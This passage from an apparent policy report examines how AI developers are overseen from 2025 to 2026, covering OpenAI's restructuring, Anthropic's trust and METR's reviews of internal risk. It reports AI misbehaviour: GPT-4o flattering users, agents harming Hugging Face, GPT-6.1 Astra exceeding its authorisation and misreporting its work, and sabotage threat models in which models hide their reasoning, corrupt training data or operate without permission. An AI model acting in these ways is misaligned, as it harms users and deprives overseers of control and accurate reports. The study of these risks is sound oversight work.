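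### Users bring back GPT-4o

The quickest change the public obtained from a developer in these years came from user complaints, not a consultation. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman promised that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and within a week it had returned. He also promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it again.

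The protest was what Hirschman called "voice," backed by a credible threat of exit. The protesters included monthly subscribers who could cancel in a minute, and their complaint was easy to understand and to satisfy. Survey participants had no comparable leverage.

The demand for GPT-4o is harder to welcome, because the quality that made some users loyal to it was close to one that had worried OpenAI's testers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update partly because the users who tried it liked it. By November several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicidal users. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death in the first of these cases. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o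 had not necessarily been harmed by it, and many valued it for ordinary reasons such as help with writing.

OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying customers had been able to choose the model since August, but it suggests that fewer subscribers would leave this time. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed the model anyway. Users' influence in August had depended on how much losing them would cost OpenAI, and they had not gained any right to be consulted.

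### The boycott of early 2026

A campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting President Trump, and to US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. MIT Technology Review reported in February 2026 that more than 17,000 people had signed up on the campaign's website.

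The campaign grew after OpenAI agreed at the end of that month to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work, just after the government broke with Anthropic over limits on military use. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295% more often on 28 February than the day before, TechCrunch reported. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans.

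Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice, because people who boycott a company leave in order to change it and may come back. This boycott probably contributed to the revised contract, but it is impossible to measure how much, since AI researchers, including some at OpenAI, were also objecting. The 295% figure is a change from one day to the next, not a count of people, and someone who deletes an app may keep their subscription or return later.

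The episode shows that some customers will punish a developer for something that does not affect their own use of the product, at least when the issue is prominent and a rival has visibly taken a different position. Neither condition holds for outside evaluation. Few people follow how many days METR had with a model, and a user who did would struggle to find a large developer whose arrangements were clearly better on all six tests. QuitGPT's complaints were about politics and government contracts. The civil-society groups that opposed OpenAI's change of corporate form took their complaints to state attorneys general, who had legal powers that customers lack.

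### Whether participation constrains a company

The best argument for these exercises is that a developer has to choose values for its models, and a choice informed by a thousand people is better than one made by a few dozen employees. Anthropic said in its policy brief *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) that public input made its models more representative, accountable and transparent. The case is strongest when the public gives developers information. People told Anthropic that accessibility mattered to them, and they told OpenAI how an assistant should respond to someone who hints at suicide. Employees might have thought of both, but those at Anthropic had not written down accessibility.

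Defenders can also argue that making the early experiments binding would have been reckless. Opinions shifted from day to day, the samples missed people without good internet access, and participants judged each answer without weighing it against other aims. A company that learns how to consult people well can give them more power later, and OpenAI left room for that by saying "at least for now."

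Critics object that consultation lets a company appear to have public approval while keeping control. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in 2023, when it listed "participation washing" among the problems that grant applicants should address. Its own survey shows how this can happen. Participants ranked answers OpenAI had selected, a model OpenAI had trained compared their choices with OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI announced that people around the world largely agreed with it. Each step had a practical reason, and OpenAI published the survey's limitations. But someone who read only the headline would think that participants had endorsed the rules, which most of them had probably never seen.

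The OpenAI survey counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The public constitution briefly reached a higher rung because votes determined most of a model's principles, but customers did not use that model. Both exercises fail the test that a company must not be able to end the arrangement, and neither required the company to act on a result it disliked.

None of the three participation exercises is known to have constrained commercial development by leading a company to give up revenue or delay a product. Where respondents to the 2025 survey disagreed with OpenAI's caution, they wanted more permissive products. Users did change commercial decisions in August 2025, when OpenAI kept a model in service that it had meant to replace, and perhaps in March 2026. Being more responsive to users would not necessarily make a company more careful.

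Nobody asked citizens about risk, so their answers don't show that they would always choose the riskier option. A representative group that spent several days studying evidence from METR, the developers and their critics might set a stricter or looser threshold for release than a company would. OpenAI and Anthropic could hold such an exercise without making it binding, and promise in advance to publish their reasons if they rejected the result, much as Meta must respond to its Oversight Board.

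## OpenAI's conversion, Anthropic's trust and the stock market, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 OpenAI said it was exploring a change that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. The part that makes ChatGPT would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares in it.

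OpenAI said it needed to change its structure to raise more money. In March 2025 it completed a $40 billion funding round that valued it at $300 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). SoftBank, the Japanese group that led the round, could reduce its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

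Customers had no formal say in the plan, but Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, did. OpenAI's nonprofit operated in California and was incorporated in Delaware, so either of them could challenge in court a deal that misused the charity's assets.

### Why the nonprofit kept control

In April 2025 more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to investigate OpenAI, which they said now meant to give AI's benefits to "a handful of corporate investors and high-level employees". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit, not selling it. The same month, former OpenAI employees and Nobel laureates signed an open letter asking both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had earlier urged Bonta to consider dissolving the nonprofit and giving its money to other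 charities.

OpenAI dropped the separation in May. Public Citizen's complaint that this was "a commitment to maintain the status quo" was fair, but keeping the status quo was a large part of what most of the other campaigners had asked for.

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the company made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes his office's work as a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations". The petition and the open letter probably made it harder for either official to approve the plan without close scrutiny, but nobody can say how much harder.

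OpenAI therefore left the nonprofit in control under legal pressure, while at least one large investor wanted a different structure. This is poor evidence that a developer will accept oversight unprompted. But OpenAI negotiated instead of fighting, and it accepted safety terms that went well beyond protecting the charity's money, which is some evidence of willingness to be overseen.

### What the nonprofit gave up and received

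The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. Jennings issued a "statement of no objection", and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' returns in place since 2019.

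Whether this was a good exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Call the total profit it ever pays out V, and the most that investors could have received under the old limits C. The nonprofit would once have received V − C, or nothing if V never rose above C. With 26% of the shares it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when

V − C = 0.26V, which gives V = C/0.74, or about 1.35C.

Suppose C were $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out a total of $1 trillion, the Foundation would now get $260 billion, compared with nothing under the old rules. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the Foundation would get $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The comparison is rough, because C is not public, some limits were due to rise over time, and the calculation covers only the shares the Foundation received at the outset. Still, the new terms give the nonprofit more unless OpenAI is spectacularly successful.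 In that case, which OpenAI had designed the limits for, the nonprofit gets much less.

The Foundation can also spend its new wealth sooner, which is useful to a charity. But its power over the company comes from a separate set of shares.

### What California secured

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms that OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to with Attorney General Bonta. The two parties take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

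| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Special "Class N" shares give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell major assets. | The Foundation's board; the attorney general in court |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorney general in court |
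| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the Foundation can demand precautions or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; the attorney general in court |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair, and within a year one more director, sit only on the Foundation's board. | The attorney general in court |
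| Independent directors | They form a majority of the company's board. None may be an employee or manager, and the board itself decides whether other ties compromise them. | The attorney general, who would have to challenge the board's judgment |
| Notice to the state | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. | The attorney general, who can hire experts at the Foundation's expense |

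Delaware obtained similar terms, including the two separate directors and advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

On the sixth test, whether the company can end the arrangement, this was much stronger than anything OpenAI had accepted before. OpenAI had been able to reinterpret its Charter and to change its voluntary commitments whenever it liked, but it made these promises to an official who can sue.

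Almost all oversight from outside the boardroom, however, depends on the attorney general. The memorandum gives employees, campaigners and the public no right to enforce it. The state has a right to three weeks' notice of a change but no veto, so an attorney general who objected would need a court to stop it. The Foundation may also give up its Class N shares if its own board decides to. Renny Hwang, a lawyer at OpenAI's operating company, signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, which suggests that the two were not very separate.

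The rule on safety decisions goes further than ordinary law for public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh a safety delay against lost revenue. But the rule governs directors' reasons, which are hard to prove. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, so a director who wants to release a model can sincerely argue that people will benefit from having it sooner, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary by Bracy and Aguilar (2026), also notes that the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security". OpenAI could therefore treat a decision to give outside testers one week instead of six as a matter of scheduling rather than safety.

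The memorandum does not require OpenAI to let outside evaluators examine its models. The attorney general may hire experts to review major corporate changes, but not to test a model before release. California strengthened the directors' power over OpenAI but gave neither the directors nor the state an independent source of information about the company's products.

### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the 2025 open letter, used public information to assess 20 commitments in the agreement.

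| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's special shares; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorney general; the committee's contractual approval right |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Protection of teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; independent directors |
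| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Board committees; the first annual report; the second separate director |

The campaigners opposed the restructuring and had a strong incentive to find breaches, so five clear passes and no proven breach is a respectable result. But "presumed compliant" mostly means that there is no public evidence of a breach. Nearly a year after the deal, lawyers who had followed it closely could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments.

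The best evidence that the safety committee has any effect came from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified under oath at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that management had not resisted. That is more than the board of 2023 could show. The models, dates and reasons are not public, so some of these delays may have come before the restructuring.

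The Foundation has done less on staffing. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive that September. Not For Private Gain found no sign of anyone overseeing the company full-time, and the safety committee consists of part-time directors. Under the memorandum, the company must supply, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. So if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation has probably not pressed for more. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

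The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 exposed a gap in oversight that staff alone might not have closed. OpenAI's agents did the damage during internal testing, when there was no release to halt. On 27 June, responders at OpenAI had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them was unnecessary. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, but it is not known whether anyone told it about these warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

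### Two directors out of eleven

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second separate director. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In the Foundation's announcement, Taylor said Christiano would strengthen the board's oversight and the safety committee's work.

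The coalition that grew out of the April 2025 petition judged in its *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the other two wanted to remove a company director over a safety dispute, they would need four of those nine to join them for a majority.

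Some overlap between the boards could help keep the Foundation's directors informed. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 believed he was keeping things from them, and a Foundation board with no seats on the company's board might know even less. But California had already addressed this lack of information by giving Kolter the right to attend the company's board meetings and receive its papers, and Christiano attends as a non-voting observer. More directors could have the same arrangement without owing duties to the company.

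The report card also lists directors' outside interests. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman had more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The coalition calls this self-dealing, though a shareholding does not prove that anyone steered a contract. These interests do raise doubts about letting OpenAI's board decide which of its own members are independent.

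One of the coalition's charges, that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission as part of the restructuring, is shaky. The coalition cites Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026), but Willison had dated the shorter wording to 2024, before the deal. The memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, rated that commitment as kept.

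OpenAI does not appear to have answered the report card in public. When its restructuring closed, it had claimed "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". That claim is defensible if the comparison is with a company whose directors answer only to shareholders. But OpenAI has not met the coalition's standard, which was a nonprofit whose directors are independent of the business.

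### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing after the Hugging Face attack and as a new model, Astra, approached the highest cyber-risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. A month later, it decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done.

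Management probably made these decisions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the normal procedure, in which an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, and the committee can intervene. CBS News attributed the GPT-6.1 decision to the company and did not mention the committee. Not For Private Gain also described the August pause as the company's decision. Neither account rules out the committee's involvement, and it could still have been involved, because some of the delays the committee caused became public only when a lawyer asked Kolter about them during his testimony.

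If management did act alone, the episode supports the case for self-regulation, because a company under heavy competitive pressure withheld a finished product. But the circumstances were unusually favourable to restraint. Paying customers would have disliked the fault, since few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and gives a poor account of what it did. OpenAI also announced the decision after a summer of incidents, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The evidence for self-regulation would be stronger if OpenAI withheld a model that customers loved, during a quieter period, because it endangered other people.

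### The Musk trial

Elon Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of "stealing a charity". After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that he had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity.

International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for Musk's first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. Any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory verdict. The court therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) explains.

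Musk called this a technicality. But time limits have a serious purpose, and thousands of people had invested money or years of work in OpenAI's for-profit arm after the company announced it in 2019. OpenAI's lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he did. His company xAI's appeal, which was in the news in July, concerned a separate claim about trade secrets.

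The attorneys general could still raise the issue. Bonta's promise not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved his other rights. An Economic Security Project press release says the coalition has asked him to revisit the deal. When he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, his reported claims were public nuisance and unfair business practices, with no mention of the memorandum (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

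Outsiders learned more about how OpenAI is governed from Musk's lawsuit, which he lost, than from any voluntary disclosure. The lawsuit produced Kolter's account of the delays, details of Altman's investments and the messages in which Microsoft's executives discussed OpenAI's new board. This information came from a hostile billionaire with the power to demand documents, not from an overseer OpenAI had invited, and the public cannot count on such a person to step in.

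The same legal power can discourage criticism. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the Foundation subpoenaed nonprofit critics during litigation over the restructuring. Subpoenas are ordinary in a lawsuit, but the legal fees alone can give a small charity a reason not to speak out.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never been a charity, so no attorney general supervises its assets as charitable property. Its founders designed a trust as their own check on the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors of public benefit corporations to consider the public but does not make them answer to it, a gap the trust is meant to fill. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and its chair, Neil "Buddy"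 Shah, comes from global health.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, described how control of the company is divided. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven founders hold another special share through a jointly owned company. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Ordinary shareholders have the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they buy.

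The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to act through the four directors it elects. If those directors wanted to hold a model back for two months and Amodei refused, they could outvote the other three, and the founders could not remove them. The founders could abolish the trust itself only if all seven agreed and a majority of voting shareholders approved, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

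Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might still ally against the trust in a dispute over safety. A shareholder vote would do little to protect the trust if the founders' 50.1% counted towards it. Tallarita's remark that the founders would need allies suggests that their 50.1% does not count, or at least would not be enough. Even so, the founders and employees hold enormous stakes, and OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 with less at stake. Each Anthropic founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the flotation, though the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

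| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body meant to protect the mission | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Directors it appoints | All | Four of seven |
| Separation from the company | Nine of eleven Foundation directors also sit on the company's board | Trustees have no financial stake |
| What directors may weigh on safety | Only the mission | The mission, shareholders and people the company affects |
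| Express power to halt a release | The Foundation's safety committee | None reported for the trust |
| How the arrangement could end | The Foundation gives up its special shares | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree |
| State's role | Notice of major changes, and a right to sue under the agreement | No comparable agreement |

OpenAI's Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic, but the trust is better separated from the company it oversees. If Anthropic's trustees had the Foundation's powers, they would be a stronger overseer than either company has now.

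The Anthropic arrangement also depends more on individuals. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to leave release decisions to the board. At the time of the October filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI safety, though Narasimhan's company needs regulators' approval before it can sell its main products.

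Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its usual rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The trust was meant to keep investors from overriding the mission, but the resulting exemption has given management more influence over who joins the board.

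### Whether shareholders help

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for its own share offering in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed the listing. Bracy and Aguilar's coalition had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks. The coalition pointed out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the company's directors. That ought to worry investors who want the highest return, but for anyone else it is one of the better features of the deal, because the Foundation can keep control of the company without a financial interest in it.

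A stock market listing does force a company to disclose information. Anthropic had to publish its voting arrangements, its finances and its assessment of its risks. OpenAI would have to disclose its significant dealings with businesses that its directors partly own, which outsiders learned about mainly from the Musk trial. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. A listed company must publish much more, and it cannot stop when reporting becomes inconvenient, as several developers did with the Transparency Index.

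Shareholders can also sue. Investors may have a claim if a listed developer calls its safety testing rigorous and they lose money when that proves false. Delaware law also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if they think the directors are neglecting its public purpose. To do so, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, once the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's flotation, 2% would have been worth $30 billion, so listing allowed many more people to bring such a case. Winning would not be easy, because judges generally defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

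These tools protect investors first. A developer must tell them what would affect the value of their shares, and a danger to other people counts only if it might lead to lawsuits, new laws or lost sales. Companies also learn to warn about every possible risk. Anthropic told investors there was "no assurance" that its safeguards would prove adequate, a warning that gives it some protection in court but contains no information about any particular model. Investors rely on auditors to examine the accounts, but no equivalent rule requires anyone to examine the models. On the six tests, a listing lets outsiders learn more about a company's finances and who controls it, but little more about its technology.

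The opposing fear is that shareholders will punish caution. Tallarita told NPR that when a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will put pressure on the company. Anthropic's shareholders would have trouble applying that pressure by voting, since the founders and the trust hold the decisive votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company has warned them its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares. Commercial pressure is also not new. SoftBank could push OpenAI to restructure even though its shares were not publicly traded, and NDTV Profit put Anthropic's cloud computing liabilities at $750 billion, which will require enormous sales whoever owns the shares.

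Insulating managers from shareholders also shuts out shareholders who want more caution. Activist investors raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle child-safety claims. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, so the activists could lose every vote even if they were right. The same could happen to a shareholder who asked Anthropic to give outside evaluators more access.

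The share price may influence Anthropic more through its staff than through its annual meetings. Its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, and those who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. They can now see each afternoon how investors react to a delay. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release in the spring of 2026, and Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped make that possible. But Anthropic was still a private company then, and Gadinis added that it believed it was ahead of its rivals.

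## Outside reviews of risk inside the companies, 2025 to mid-2026

Investors learn little about how a developer uses its models before release from its financial accounts. Until 2025, most outside evaluators also learned little about this, because they usually got a nearly finished model and a launch date. METR explained in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) why such late access was not enough.

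A powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, unlike a car or a toy, which mostly endangers people after it is sold. Thieves might copy the model, employees might misuse it, and it might pursue aims nobody intended while staff are training it or using it in their research. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of this. Cancelling the release doesn't remove the danger of theft, because the files still exist.

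METR still wanted tests before release, which can catch dangers from customers' misuse. It also wanted developers to test models before their own staff used them widely, to guard the models better, and to publish how they decide whether to build more powerful ones. A check before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

The risk from a model used inside a company also depends on how the company works. A model that can change its successor's training data unsupervised is riskier than the same model at a company where someone checks every change. An evaluator with access only to the model cannot tell whether anyone checks. To find out, the evaluator has to read internal documents and talk to staff. Those sources also hold the developer's most valuable secrets, so giving an outsider access to them is better evidence of openness than giving access to a model for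 a week.

### METR checks Anthropic's own risk report

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. It asked METR to examine the argument, and METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that October.

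Anthropic had considered nine ways in which sabotage could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research or corrupting the training data of later models. Its low estimate rested mainly on three claims about Opus 4:

1. It was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On such tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
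3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR worked on the review for about two months. It read the full report alongside the version meant for the public, and Anthropic gave it three kinds of non-public evidence:

- **Existing documents.** These included a critique by an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety work, samples from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its risk thresholds.
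- **Written answers.** METR sent a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, and followed up on the replies.
- **Interviews.** METR asked to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could look for inconsistencies. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately.

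The written answers produced the most useful discovery. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave it out while still having it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A test of the finished model would probably have missed the mistake, because it concerned how Anthropic had trained the model.

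METR agreed that the risk from both models was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed three and nine. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to act on a bad aim without putting it into words, so the lack of suspicious reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. It also found that Anthropic had not shown how difficult its own precautions would make some kinds of sabotage. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, though that reason gets weaker with each new model.

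METR could verify only part of what Anthropic told it. Before publishing, it managed to interview only one employee, whose account broadly matched the company's. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown, though those estimates helped rule out a sudden jump in ability. It had only Anthropic's word that no employee had reported a sabotage-related breach of the safety framework. METR said its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

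A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to read METR's review before publication, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic would use this right to protect secrets, not to approve conclusions, but that understanding would not have protected METR in a dispute. METR also commented on the confidential passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its own report. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable, and named the only ones that affected its judgment. This is a sensible way to handle secrets, because readers can at least hear from someone who has seen the redacted passages, though it works only if they trust METR.

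The review was far more thorough than the testing of GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, the risk and the argument, and could expect a good result because the model's abilities were modest. It would be more impressive if a developer invited the same scrutiny when it expected to do badly.

### Four companies in one report

For its next big project, the Frontier Risk Report published in May 2026, METR did its own assessment rather than start from a company's argument. It assessed AI agents, systems that complete tasks over many steps, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public facts such as how they used those models. They also let METR read the models' chains of thought, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's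 announcement. Anthropic went further and had a METR researcher work inside the company for three weeks.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without permission, that the companies could still have stopped them, and that the risk would grow in the following months.

Each company received a private report and then approved which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. METR does not appear to have let any company veto its conclusions, but a company could have withheld the detail that would make an awkward conclusion convincing. METR's main finding also covers all four companies together, so readers cannot tell from it which was best protected. King and Lenox had a similar worry about the chemical industry's common code, which made clean and dirty firms look alike. But companies may find it easier to take part alongside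 competitors when none of them will be ranked last.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the models METR has evaluated in partnership with their developers, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta also took part this time, which was a real advance.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and eight of them were not in the report: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. xAI's absence matters most because its models compete with the leaders' best. It has given METR access to models and free use of them for other work, so it is not opposed to METR in general. Amazon has also helped METR pilot risk assessments. No Chinese developer took part, though METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. It is not clear whom METR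 invited, so a company's absence does not prove that it refused.

METR thinks that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model at its release. One advantage is that no product launch is held up, so a finding that takes three extra weeks does the developer little harm. This removes one of the main reasons to rush evaluators or keep them out.

METR also accepts no payment from developers for this work, though it does accept free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A developer that disliked METR's report could not cut its income, but could decline to take part next time, which would still hurt METR. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), a comparison of developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had judged in December 2025 that outside reviews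 were "far from independent". The Frontier Risk Report was more independent than most, but each company could still choose whether to join.

The companies have some reason to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026 in its *Updates*. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

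### What a full audit would require

METR and the companies agreed on the terms of both exercises between themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a standard arrangement to replace such one-off deals. Miles Brundage had led the 2020 paper that recommended a task force on audits, and had since moved from OpenAI to AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits.

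The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, they would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when those stopped being true. For example, an audit of a model's safeguards might expire when the company replaced them.

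Brundage and colleagues also graded audits by how much confidence they can support, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | A starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
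| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Research and trials, since it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Research and trials, since it is not yet feasible |

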